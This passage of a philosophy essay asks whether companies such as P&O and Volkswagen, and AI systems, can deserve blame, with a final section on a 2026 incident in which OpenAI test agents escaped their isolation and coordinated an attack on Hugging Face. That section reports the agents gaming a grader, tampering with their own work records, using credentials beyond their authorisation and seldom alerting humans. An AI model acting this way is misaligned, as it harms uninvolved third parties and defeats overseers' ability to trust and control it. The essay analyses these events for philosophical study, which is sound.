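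Leffler supports the second premise with examples. In one, you are a president who has to settle a wage dispute. The workers want a rise, the companies want to make investments, and you can satisfy only one side. Your advisers say that both choices would satisfy desires equally and that nothing else important depends on the decision. Leffler thinks you should obviously choose the workers.

Leffler compares punishing a man who drives an extremely wasteful car and denies climate change with punishing an energy company that does as much damage and spreads the same misinformation. The driver may deserve our anger, but killing or mutilating him would be monstrous. Shutting the company down or breaking it up, however, seems quite acceptable. Leffler is more confident of these judgements than of any theory that puts companies on a par with people.

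He explains this by comparing companies to philosophical zombies. He thinks a state that nobody could experience is not a mental state, so he concludes that companies have no mental states and only mimic agents that do.

The examples suggest only that a company lacks something, which may well be feeling, that would make its welfare matter as ours does. A functionalist can agree and still say that the company has real beliefs and desires. To show that a company has no beliefs, Leffler also needs his premise that every mental state must be one its owner could experience, and functionalists reject that premise.

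Leffler also leaves more room for corporate blame than his talk of zombies suggests. He says his arguments leave the status of companies as moral agents "mostly untouched", and he allows that a company with functional versions of the abilities that responsibility requires might be apt for praise and blame. He doubts whether actual companies have those abilities. For companies that lack them, he suggests that we bluff, as we already do with children. A parent may blame a small boy for eating a sweet, knowing that he could not resist it, in the hope that he will do better next time. We can moralise at companies for the same reason.

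This resembles Pettit's point about teenagers, except that Leffler is open about the pretence. A company might be harder to fool than a small boy, because it has lawyers and a public relations department. If its managers came to believe that nobody really held it responsible, they might treat public anger as a routine part of doing business, so people would have a reason to keep quiet about the pretence.

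The families of the *Herald*'s victims seem to have wanted both reform and recognition. Spooner (1995), in an account of their campaign, writes that they left compensation to individuals and their lawyers and worked together to "salvage something worthwhile from so many avoidable deaths". Eight years after the disaster, he reported some progress on safer ferries and on the law of corporate crime. Leffler can explain why blaming the company was worthwhile for the sake of those reforms. He has more difficulty with relatives who thought the company had wronged them and wanted a court to say so. They were not bluffing, and on his view they were right only if P&O had abilities that he suspects many companies lack.

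If the relatives were also demanding that somebody feel sorry, people at the company could. After the trial collapsed, the captain's lawyer said that the memory of that night would stay with him for the rest of his life. The captain was grieving over a disaster he had played a part in, but he was also an officer of the company that the inquiry had condemned. Björnsson and Hess do not need his feelings to be the company's. Someone who thinks that blame demands felt remorse, and who still wants to blame the company, has to explain how feelings like his could belong to the company.

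## Volkswagen: can a company feel guilt through its employees?

The captain of the *Herald* grieved over an accident that nobody at his company had wanted, whereas employees at Volkswagen cheated on purpose for almost ten years.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how Volkswagen's engineers cheated American emissions tests. In 2006, they began to design a diesel engine that would meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. American regulators tested cars on rollers, using a published sequence of speeds, so the engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test, but on the road it cut them back so far that the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted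 amount.

Prosecutors say people disagreed about the project at a meeting, and the head of engine development let it go ahead. When parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected the strain of running in test mode and explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers had the software check the angle of the steering wheel so that it could detect tests better. They installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers it would fix problems with durability and emissions. That same year, researchers at West Virginia University published a study showing that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than on the rollers. For over 18 months, employees answered regulators' questions with false technical explanations.

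Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Detroit in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. About 590,000 cars in the United States had the emissions-cheating software. The company agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, three years' probation and an independent monitor. Including compensation, it paid more than $20 billion in the United States, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP*.

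The cases against individuals have taken much longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence and had to pay 1.1 million euros. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that this verdict is final. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol* reports that one was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four convictions are under appeal. Another trial opened in April 2026 with five defendants, including a supplier, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Landgericht Braunschweig* (2026).

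The last of the large trials opened on 24 November 2026. Its six defendants either deny the charges or have yet to answer them. The trial concerns more than nine million vehicles, according to dpa's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026), and the court has set aside more than 150 days for it, up to December 2028. Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive when the scandal broke, denies any criminal responsibility. The court has provisionally halted his case because he is too ill to stand trial.

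The four managers convicted in 2025 see themselves as scapegoats. But when American prosecutors announced charges against six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, the deputy attorney general insisted that this "wasn't simply the action of some faceless, multinational corporation". The Uehiro Centre's *Are corporations moral agents* (2015), written three months after the scandal broke, asked whether Volkswagen itself might bear some of the responsibility. These views are compatible because both the managers and the company could deserve blame.

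Volkswagen passes both tests for agency. Its management wanted to sell "clean diesel" cars in America, its engineers believed that an engine that met emissions limits without cheating would not sell, and this desire and this belief led to a plan. An observer who knew about the software, and assumed that Volkswagen wanted to protect its American sales, could have predicted that it would answer each new question from regulators with another excuse. The company also seems to meet List and Pettit's three conditions. It could have cancelled the project, and it employed plenty of people who could judge that lying to regulators was wrong. But if blame also requires moral self-awareness, as Collins thinks, then either Volkswagen could feel that it was doing wrong or we should resent only the people who worked there.

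### Could Volkswagen itself be conscious?

One way for Volkswagen to feel guilt would be for the company as a whole to have experiences of its own. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States probably has such experiences. By materialism he means the view that experience comes from matter organised in the right way. Kramer sets out the steps of the argument in *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021).

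Materialists generally agree that rabbits are conscious. A bowl of chicken soup contains much the same chemicals as a brain, so the brain must be conscious because of how it is organised. An alien with a very different body could then be conscious too, even if it did its thinking in its limbs. If the alien could detach its limbs and they went on exchanging signals as before, it would be strange for its experiences to stop whenever a limb came off. So a conscious being can have parts that do not touch. The United States may be such a being, because its people exchange huge amounts of information and it responds to the world around it. If this is right, a company with hundreds of thousands of employees might be conscious as well.

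One could object that the parts of the United States are conscious, while brain cells are not. Hilary Putnam ruled out such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain has parts that can feel pain separately. Kramer replies that this simply assumes groups cannot be conscious. He also borrows a case from Ned Block, in which a tiny conscious creature enters your brain and takes over the job of one cell. Under a rule like Putnam's, either you or the creature would suddenly have to stop being conscious, although you might notice no difference.

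List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, agrees that groups can be conscious in one sense. An organisation can be aware of something if it holds an explicit belief about it and can report and use that belief. In this sense, Volkswagen was aware in 2014 that the regulators were asking questions. However, List doubts that it is like anything to be a group, and he gives a tentative argument based on integrated information theory, which he acknowledges is controversial. The theory measures how conscious a system is by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is roughly the information that the system produces as a whole beyond what its parts produce separately.

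Two clerks each have a card that reads either "yes" or "no", and every minute each clerk changes his card to match what the other's showed a minute ago. If you look at both cards now, you can work out what both showed a minute ago, which narrows four possibilities down to one and so gives you two bits of information. But if you study one clerk alone, you can't learn anything from his card about what it showed before, because he copied it from the other clerk. All the information comes from the connection between them, so Φ is two bits. If each clerk instead leaves his own card as it is, you learn just as much by studying them separately, and Φ is zero.

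List thinks most organisations are closer to the second pair of clerks, for three reasons. Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units, so the people in a department depend on each other more than on other departments. Even the board, which might seem to be the organisation's brain, would work much as before if a random process replaced part of it. On a board of nine that decides by majority, for example, one random vote changes the result only if the other eight directors are evenly split. Finally, most information processing in an organisation takes place inside individual heads. List concludes that groups have at most a trivial amount of consciousness.

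Kramer answers each of these points. He accepts that the personnel department can ignore what the press office is doing, but says that when a company acts as a whole, it combines information from all its departments, as the brain combines the work of separate circuits when we see a ball. He argues that replacing one player at random would ruin a tennis doubles pair, because the other would have to cover the whole court. He also says that when people brainstorm, the useful ideas often come from connections between what different people say.

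Under some versions of integrated information theory, companies would still not be conscious. Its leading defenders, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, hold that when one system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Human brains integrate far more than companies do, so the employees would be conscious and the company would not. Kramer rejects this part of the theory. He thinks several people can experience the same scene, so a group's experience need not rule out its members' experiences.

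Kramer's examples make a better case for group consciousness in tennis partners than in Volkswagen. List was writing about large companies with departments, like Volkswagen, and nobody has calculated Φ for one. Kramer claims only that groups can be conscious in principle and that we have some reason to think existing groups could be.

Even if a company were conscious, it might not feel guilt. Kramer suggests that a group's experiences would depend on its tasks. A platoon might see and hear the enemy but have no sense of touch, and a company might be unconscious whenever its employees went home. If he is right, Volkswagen might have experienced something while designing engines without having any feelings about whether its behaviour was wrong.

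Kenneth Silver argues that humans are badly placed to judge whether corporations are conscious, given the kind of creatures we are. This is a good reason to be cautious about List's conclusion, but it does not help anyone who wants to blame Volkswagen. If blame required Volkswagen to have experiences, and we could not tell whether it had any, its customers could never know whether their resentment was apt. Collins agrees with the majority that organisations have no experiences of their own, and looks for feelings of guilt in their employees instead.

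### Lena and Jonas

On Collins's account, a company is aware of its own wrongdoing if, and because, one of its members is aware of it on the company's behalf. The member thinks that "this first-personal agent" did wrong, is doing wrong or will do wrong, where the agent is whoever she means by "I" or "we" when thinking as the company. Collins adds that she must have this awareness within the remit of her role, because of that role, while performing it, and while adopting the company's point of view.

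Imagine an engineer called Lena, whose job at Volkswagen in 2013 is to check that engine software complies with American law. She reads the code, realises what it is for, and thinks with a sinking feeling, "We're cheating."

Her awareness falls within her role, because Volkswagen employs her to judge whether the software is acceptable. A cook who overheard two engineers discussing the software in the canteen might be just as horrified, but judging it is not part of his job.

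She is also aware of the cheating because of her role. Her job required her to read the code, and people at Volkswagen expect someone in her position to care whether the company breaks the law. It would be different if she had stopped caring about her work and felt bad only because her brother, an environmental campaigner, had made her promise to tell him about any cheating.

She feels the guilt while performing her role, at her desk with the code in front of her. If she had first felt it on a beach, while thinking about her own life, Volkswagen would not have felt anything at that moment.

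Finally, Lena is thinking from Volkswagen's point of view, which consists of the company's beliefs and aims. Volkswagen tells its customers that its diesels are clean and, let us suppose, has committed itself to obeying the law wherever it sells cars. She reasons from these commitments, so by "we" she means Volkswagen. She might privately think the American limits are absurd and still feel, as the person who checks the software, that Volkswagen is doing wrong.

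Jonas, who sits at the next desk, wrote part of the code. While testing it one afternoon, he feels sick. "I've become a cheat," he thinks. "What would my father say?" We can suppose that he meets the first three conditions, since he is at work, assessing his own code is part of his job, and the job has made him aware of what he did. But he is thinking about himself, from his own point of view. His guilt may be more painful than Lena's, but on Collins's account Volkswagen feels nothing through him.

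Volkswagen would still be to blame even if nobody like Lena had ever worked there. Collins requires only that a company, like an individual, have the capacity for moral self-awareness, so it is enough that someone in her role could have felt as she did. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by making sure its staff never thought about what they were doing.

### Why the guilt would belong to Volkswagen

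Collins denies that the guilt is just Lena's guilt about Volkswagen. Lena does the feeling, but two of the ingredients come from the company. Her role exists only within a structure that settles whom she reports to and what she can approve. The beliefs and aims she reasons from are also the company's, because Volkswagen's procedures produced them and because we need them to explain what the company does.

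Collins's own example is a university that falls in the international rankings. As a private person, she might not care about rankings. But if her university has a culture in which staff are expected to care, she may feel humiliated when she is working and thinking as a member of staff. She says that the university is then humiliated, and that she "houses" the feeling.

On her view, an emotion like humiliation or guilt has a felt part and a part made up of beliefs and preferences. In this case the employee has the feeling, while the beliefs and preferences come from the organisation. She treats the emotion as an amalgam that cannot be taken apart, and attributes all of it to the organisation, of which the employee is a material part. In *I, Volkswagen*, she likewise describes members as the "flesh-and-blood material constituents" of a collective.

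On this account, organisations do not have every feeling that their employees have at work. If Lena is hungry at her desk, Volkswagen is not hungry, because no role at Volkswagen requires anyone to feel hunger. Collins thinks that even a group on hunger strike is probably not hungry, since hunger is just a feeling, with no belief or aim that could come from the group.

Collins distinguishes her view from those of two other philosophers who have written about how a group can be aware of itself. One of them, Hans Bernhard Schmid, is interested in the sense of "us" that people have when they do something together. According to Schmid, two friends carrying a piano downstairs are each aware of the activity as *ours* before thinking about it, much as you are aware of your own headache as yours. They don't have to infer it from observing that they belong to a group. Collins calls this shared self-awareness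 because all the participants have it. In her own account, one member is enough, so Lena can house Volkswagen's guilt even if everyone else at the company is happy with the software.

Philip Pettit examines how a group can think of itself as "I" or "we". Suppose a regulator orders "the manufacturer of the vehicles listed below" to recall them. Volkswagen's lawyers could know that the manufacturer had to act without realising that the manufacturer was Volkswagen. Once they realise it, the company can act on the order. Pettit's account covers this kind of self-reference, but he does not claim that the group feels anything. Collins adds the feeling, but she needs self-reference too, since Lena has to think "we are cheating" and not merely "some company is cheating".

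### One feeling and two owners

Collins discusses an objection that compares feelings with speech. When a spokesman says "We are sorry" for Volkswagen, both he and the company apologise, but there is only one utterance. Similarly, when Lena feels that Volkswagen is cheating, there is only one pang, so we seem to count it twice if we say that both she and Volkswagen feel it.

Collins agrees that there is one pang, and even that there is only one "subject of experience", as philosophers of mind use the phrase. But she denies that the emotion has two owners. It includes beliefs and aims that belong to Volkswagen, so it is Volkswagen's emotion, and Lena, considered apart from her job, does not have it.

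This answers the charge of double counting, but it concedes a lot about the subject of experience. Collins argued that machines are not blameworthy partly because blame aims to make its target feel remorse. When an angry customer blames Volkswagen, only an employee can feel anything. We would not normally say that a man had suffered for his crime because his accountant felt terrible about it on his behalf. Collins has to say that Lena is part of Volkswagen in a way that an accountant is not part of his client. A pain in your foot is your pain because your foot is part of you. But Lena, unlike a foot, feels the remorse herself and has a life outside the whole she belongs to.

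Olof Leffler raised a related worry about whether people can divide their lives so neatly, and whether doing so would show a lack of integrity. Collins accepts that Lena's guilt on Volkswagen's behalf may cause her to feel guilt of her own by the time she gets home, and that perhaps it should. Collins insists only that these are two different states, because one draws on the company's point of view and the other on Lena's.

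Collins also mentions a more radical way of drawing the line, from the philosopher Carol Rovane. On Rovane's view, the hours in which Lena acts for Volkswagen are strictly part of Volkswagen's life as an agent, not Lena's. The agent we call Lena is then only part of the human being with that name. Few people would accept that they stop being themselves when they start work, but Collins does not think her argument depends on this view.

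Two further cases, not taken from published criticism, challenge the account further. In the first, Lena is still feeling the pang when her manager walks in and dismisses her. Out of habit, she continues to think "we were cheating", and the sinking feeling does not change. On Collins's account, Volkswagen's guilt has just ended and any remaining guilt is Lena's. Her feeling has changed owner without changing in any way she could notice. Collins can reply that many things change owner like this. A signature from Lena that committed Volkswagen to a contract this morning would commit only her this afternoon. That reply is fair for signatures, because rules determine what a signature does, but her critics doubt that rules can also determine who is feeling something.

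In the second case, Lena keeps her job but tells nobody how she feels. The lawyers go on misleading the regulators, and the software stays in the cars. Collins's account implies that Volkswagen is aware, and feels, that it is doing wrong. A cheated customer who learned this would hardly think the company had shown remorse. This reaction suggests that one person's pang of guilt is not enough for the company to respond to blame.

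Collins can treat moral self-awareness as only the felt part of remorse and say that full remorse might also require the company to confess, pay and reform. This would bring her close to Björnsson and Hess, who think that a company can have functional guilt. The board's finding, the apology and the new procedures would serve the functions of guilt, and Lena would supply the feeling. But the imaginary ferry company that accepted its guilt against its lawyers' advice may already have given the bereaved families what they could fairly demand. If so, it is hard to see what Lena's feeling adds. Someone who thinks that the families were owed sorrow as well as reform will find it essential.

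### Can a company design guilt out of its jobs?

A company that knew about Collins's theory might try to avoid blame by rewriting its job descriptions. It could tell its engineers to make the car pass the test and that questions of right and wrong were not their business. Nobody's role would then include judging whether the company was doing wrong. If an engineer felt that it was, the feeling would fall outside her role, so it would belong to her and not to the company.

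The general problem has been published as an objection, but this application of it to Collins has not. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, points out that a group can cause its own moral incapacity. We exempt agents from blame if they cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons. If a company can destroy its own ability to do so, it seems able to exempt itself, and the gaps in responsibility that theories of group agency were supposed to close will reopen.

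De Haan's solution is that the exemption need not last, because a company can change its structure far more easily than a person can change his brain. Once the company recovers its moral capacities, it becomes responsible for what it did without them. In the United States, Volkswagen's plea agreement put an independent monitor over its compliance with the law for at least three years, and a civil settlement required it to reform how it was run. If Volkswagen had earlier designed its jobs to exclude moral judgement, reforms like these could have restored it, and de Haan would say that the company then had to answer for the fraud.

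*Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability*, a reply in the same journal, disputes this argument. Suppose two companies destroy their moral capacities and commit the same fraud, but only one later reforms. De Haan's solution seems, oddly, to make the reformed company responsible and exempt the other for as long as it stays as it is. A company that cared only about avoiding responsibility would then have a reason never to improve.

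It seems simpler to blame a company for disabling itself, as we might blame P&O for letting its communications become so chaotic. The directors who rewrote the job descriptions were performing their own roles, so one of them could have felt at the time, on the company's behalf, that it was about to do wrong. Collins's definition covers this, because it includes the thought "I *will* do wrong". But blaming the company for removing its moral judgement is not quite the same as blaming it for the fraud, which the directors may not have foreseen. This answer also does not work for a company whose founders designed it without moral judgement.

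Collins has another answer, because she thinks roles depend partly on informal expectations and culture, not only on contracts. If Volkswagen's engineers expect each other to speak up about cheating, a memo from head office will not immediately remove that from their jobs. To remove it, a company would have to corrupt its culture as well as its paperwork. Some companies do corrupt both, and on her account the most thoroughly corrupt ones could be the hardest to blame.

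Some philosophers would avoid the problem by setting companies a lower standard. In another paper, summarised by the University of Vienna, de Haan argues that both sides of the debate wrongly treat individual humans as the standard case and so require groups to meet the same conditions. According to the abstract on PhilArchive's "Citations of *I, Volkswagen*" page, Säde Hormio goes further, arguing that a group can be an appropriate target of our moral feelings without being a moral agent, because it can maintain and express moral positions of its own. Volkswagen's advertisements for clean diesel expressed such a position, and customers could resent the company for betraying it. Hormio's view makes it hard for a company to avoid blame by redesigning jobs. But advertising software can express moral positions too, so she would need another reason not to resent it.

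### A Volkswagen without employees

Automation raises a similar difficulty, which also has no published source here. Suppose Volkswagen gradually replaces its staff with software. Each program takes over one person's job and makes the decisions that person would have made. The engineers go first, then the lawyers and accountants, and finally the directors. People still own the shares, but nobody works there. The company then designs a car that recognises emissions tests, lies about it to regulators for ten years and destroys the evidence.

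If none of the programs can feel anything, Collins's account implies that this Volkswagen is not blameworthy, although the old Volkswagen was and both deceived the same customers in the same way for the same reasons. On this account, the company can feel that it is doing wrong as long as Lena still works there checking software, but it loses that ability the day she retires, even if it had ignored her for years.

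Collins could accept this result. She already thinks that complex machines are not blameworthy, and a company without people is a complex machine. If resenting an autonomous weapon is a mistake, so is resenting this company. People can still blame whoever decided to replace the staff, and a court can still make the company pay. But a supporter of Björnsson and Hess will say that the customers have the same complaint against both companies, because the automated one also had to choose between honesty and fraud and could admit what it did and make amends.

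Collins makes so much depend on Lena that this is a bigger problem for her view than its exemption of the automated company. If one employee whom the company ignores can make it a fitting target of resentment rather than a machine, we need to know why her feelings matter to the people the company cheated. Collins could require that the people who can feel guilt have some influence on what the company does. The company would then become gradually harder to blame as its employees lost influence. This requirement would also explain why one employee's unspoken guilt seems to count for so little.

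### Rights for companies that have feelings

If a company can feel guilt through its employees, it can feel other emotions through them too. Philosophers usually deny companies moral rights of their own on the grounds that companies feel nothing. Collins can't give that reason, and accepts this awkward consequence.

She is asking about what she calls fundamental rights, whose justification does not depend on anyone else's rights or interests. Volkswagen's right to own a factory is not fundamental if we grant it only because doing so is useful to human beings. But if Collins's university can be humiliated, she thinks it may have a claim, partly for its own sake, against people who humiliate it for no good reason.

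Collins argues that humiliating a university upsets the people who work there only insofar as they are acting as the university. This is her answer to the obvious objection that the humiliation matters only because it upsets them. If she does not care about rankings in her private life, then the "me" who suffers from the humiliation is part of the university. So the claim is the university's, just as her right to set deadlines for students is the university's right, which she exercises.

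This is less convincing than what she says about guilt. An unpleasant feeling at work is unpleasant for Lena even if she would not have had it without the job. That gives us a reason not to humiliate Volkswagen needlessly, but the reason seems to be that it would hurt Lena. To show that Volkswagen has a further claim, Collins has to rely again on the idea that the whole emotion belongs to the company, even though she has agreed that the company is not a separate subject of experience.

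She limits these rights to the few felt states that an organisation can have, and she doubts that hurt feelings could justify a right to vote, to assemble or to practise a religion. Human beings have those rights largely because of their dignity and equal worth, and her argument doesn't establish that companies have either. She also finds it plausible that individuals' rights will often override a company's. At most, Volkswagen might have a right not to be made to feel bad without good reason, and owners who had paid for a clean car and got a dirty one had good reason to shame it.

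Anyone who finds even this too generous can require only functional guilt of blameworthy companies, without any feeling. But then there would also be a case for blaming a machine that confessed, made amends and changed its behaviour for the right reasons.

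## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face: do current machines pass?

Collins limited her claim to the machines of the early 2020s. She thought they passed the tests for agency and could meet List and Pettit's three conditions, but did not deserve blame. Machines have changed so much since then that both parts of the claim need checking again, and an incident in July 2026 left unusually detailed evidence. While OpenAI was testing some of its models, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Engineers call a language model an "AI agent" when it can act, for example by running programs. The name doesn't settle whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense.)

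### What the agents did and what they were after

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible, and OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of them. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message asking the others for ideas. Other agents found the message and began to reply.

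OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

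METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI described them as looking for solutions online, but within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the grader would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

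The records behind METR's evidence on motives were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. It classed 97 of 100 attackers as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, with many in both groups. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and could not rule out that the model had misled it. We should therefore be cautious about which motive came first. There is better evidence that the agents held the false belief about the grader, because it appears in many of their own messages.

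### Does a simpler account predict as well?

METR took the intentional stance when it explained the attack by what the agents believed and wanted. Whether the agents pass the interpretivist test depends on whether we could explain the attack just as well without that stance. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would treat something as an agent that makes choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because a rule that leads from each position on the board to the next describes it just as well.

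OpenAI's report suggests a simpler explanation for the July agents' behaviour. During training, models sometimes earned rewards by cheating. One model was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original and copied it. Such rewards made cheating more common. The test then gave the models impossible tasks and a lot of time, and the agents with more time were more likely to join the message board. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved. Someone who knew these facts could have predicted roughly which agents would cheat without considering what any of them believed.

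But this person could not have predicted what the agents did next. A system that repeats whatever has earned it rewards should have handed in the flag as soon as it had one. Instead, agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" and looked for ways to remove the evidence from their records. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. All of this makes sense once we add that the agents wanted to pass and believed a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. They made the same kind of mistake as the tabletop robot that drove up to a shadow, which did what would have been sensible if its reading had been correct.

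One belief and one desire explain everything the agents did. A defender of the simpler account could add separate learned tendencies to avoid flags, warn newcomers and tamper with records, but would have to add another for each new kind of behavior. The agents' training history is compatible with the belief-desire explanation. It explains why they wanted to pass so badly, much as evolution explains why people get hungry, and we still use hunger to predict that someone will open the fridge.

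METR had the advantage of hindsight and could read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. A stricter test would give an analyst the messages from the first two days and ask her to predict what the agents would do on the third. Even so, the July agents pass the interpretivist test much more clearly than the tabletop robot did.

### Are there beliefs and goals inside a language model?

An engineer can find out whether a state in the tabletop robot functions as a goal by changing that state and watching what the robot does. Nobody could do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. We have to rely on work with other models and on differences between the July agents.

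Sceptics point out that a language model may give conflicting answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce words that are statistically likely to follow the words they receive. List counters with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. A person who has to get from Prague to Toronto does better with accurate beliefs about airports. Similarly, a system built only to predict the next word may predict better if it has states that represent the world accurately, even though nobody designed it to have them. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

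Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such states in 2023. As List reports, they found that language models represented where places are and when events happened, and that these representations persisted when the wording of the prompt changed. Some individual units reliably tracked coordinates in space or time. Gurnee and Tegmark cautiously concluded that the systems had basic ingredients of a model of the world.

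Functionalists require more than a map, because a belief must also combine with a goal to produce action. The July agents offer less rigorous evidence of this. Those that had seen their flag behaved differently from those that had not, as we would expect if a state representing "I have seen it" was influencing what they did. Another agent was preparing an experiment that might teach the others something about the grader. It cancelled the experiment after estimating a chance of under 5 per cent that it would be useful and perhaps more than 20 per cent that it would ruin the agent's own task. What a model writes may not reveal what drives it, but this agent's action fitted its written reasoning.

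It is harder to show that the goals were the models' own. A language model learns from human writing and can continue a text in the voices of very different characters. The July agents gave themselves code names, greeted each other with capital letters and exclamation marks, and asked each other to make sacrifices. They may have been continuing a heist story, in which case the goals belonged to the characters rather than to the models.

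In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make models more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems during the test. Because the goal depended so heavily on the setting, it looks like part of a role.

However, people also behave differently under different instructions. A new clerk might copy confidential files to finish a job faster, and stop once her manager told her not to. We would say that she had wanted to do her job all along and had now learned a rule. The July agents also really did download private files from Hugging Face, whereas an actor playing a burglar steals nothing. The states that kept the agents working towards one end for days functioned as goals, whatever persona the agents wrote in.

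The objection works better against the idea that a model has one lasting character. We can say that an agent wanted to fool the grader during its run in July, but we can't infer that the same model wants this in every run. List attributes agency to the whole system a computer is running, not to the computer itself. Here the agent is probably best identified with a single run, with its own task, memory and budget. If so, most of the agents anyone might resent for the attack stopped existing within days of it.

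Some philosophers would object here because they hold the enactivist view that a system is an agent only if it maintains itself as living things do, which Fourie (2026) describes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude on this basis that current language models are not agents. An enactivist can accept everything METR found and still deny that the systems are agents, because none of it shows that they had to act to continue existing. But someone who uses the functionalist test to show that a bank is an agent cannot consistently require this of a machine.

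### One agent or seven hundred?

Perhaps the culprit was the swarm as a whole. List does not count striking workers as a group agent, but the agents on the message board were more organised than most strikers. They divided up the work, gave each project an owner, and had standard ways of telling each other to wait. When the agent that had started the board was close to using up its budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer took over and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to find something out for the others.

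The board could also change what a member did. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered using it to ask a researcher for data. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

In other cases the organisation hardly worked. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Agents ignored requests to wait and interfered with each other's work. Anyone could post under any name, so a few agents eventually began signing their messages cryptographically. Unlike the employees' company that voted on the safety guard, the board had no regular procedure for turning the agents' views into a view of its own.

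The swarm also acted as one because nearly all its members were copies of the same model and many had the same problem, which has little to do with organisation. We can predict most of what the swarm did from what each member wanted and the fact that they could talk to each other. Moen thinks we should explain committees in the same way. METR adds that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The swarm therefore seems closer to a strike than to a company, although some teams within it may have begun to work like small organisations. OpenAI itself is a group agent by any standard that counts Volkswagen as one.

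### Did the agents know that the attack was forbidden?

List and Pettit first require a morally significant choice. The agents had one, since they could either break into the systems of a company that had no part in the test or leave the company alone. At least one agent left it alone, after judging that another agent's activity was malicious and deciding to avoid that activity.

They also require the capacity to judge the options. The records that METR published in August contradict Fortune (2026), which suggested two weeks after the attack ended that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack went beyond its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had decided the attack was a legitimate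 part of the test. But it examined only 10 to 30 records to check this, so we don't know how many of the 700 attackers understood that they were breaking the rules.

Knowing that an action breaks a test's rules is different from knowing that it is wrong, and this difference also made the studies of psychopaths hard to interpret. Some of the July agents did use moral terms. A few asked whether the attack was ethical, and one decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it considered that a serious ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

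The agents' sense of proportion was strange. The agent that objected to emailing the researcher was, judging by its name on the board, the same one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. A human burglar who refused on principle to send a misleading email would puzzle us too, but we would hardly conclude that he had no idea of right and wrong.

The attempts to tamper with records show less than they seem to about whether the agents knew they were doing wrong, although we often infer such knowledge when a person hides what he did. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in altering the account of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small trials. Their reasoning was about fooling the automatic grader, which shows that they expected to fail if it detected what they had done, but not that they thought they had wronged anyone at Hugging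 Face. Stronger evidence comes from the agents that gave harmless-sounding descriptions to the malicious material they sent to the company.

METR also searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. The agents could apparently recognise a wrong, but this seldom changed what they did. Collins accepts that a company can have a capacity without exercising it, and the same should apply to machines. Semler would add that none of these judgements requires feeling.

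The last condition is control. List thinks an agent controls an action when a state such as an intention makes the difference to it. Without the intention, the agent would not have acted, and with it, the agent would also have acted in similar circumstances. If I raise my hand to vote for a motion, my intention explains the action better than the exact state of my brain does, because I would still have raised my hand if a few brain cells had fired differently. The July agents' wish to learn about the grader seems to have made a difference in this way, although nobody could rerun the attack without that wish.

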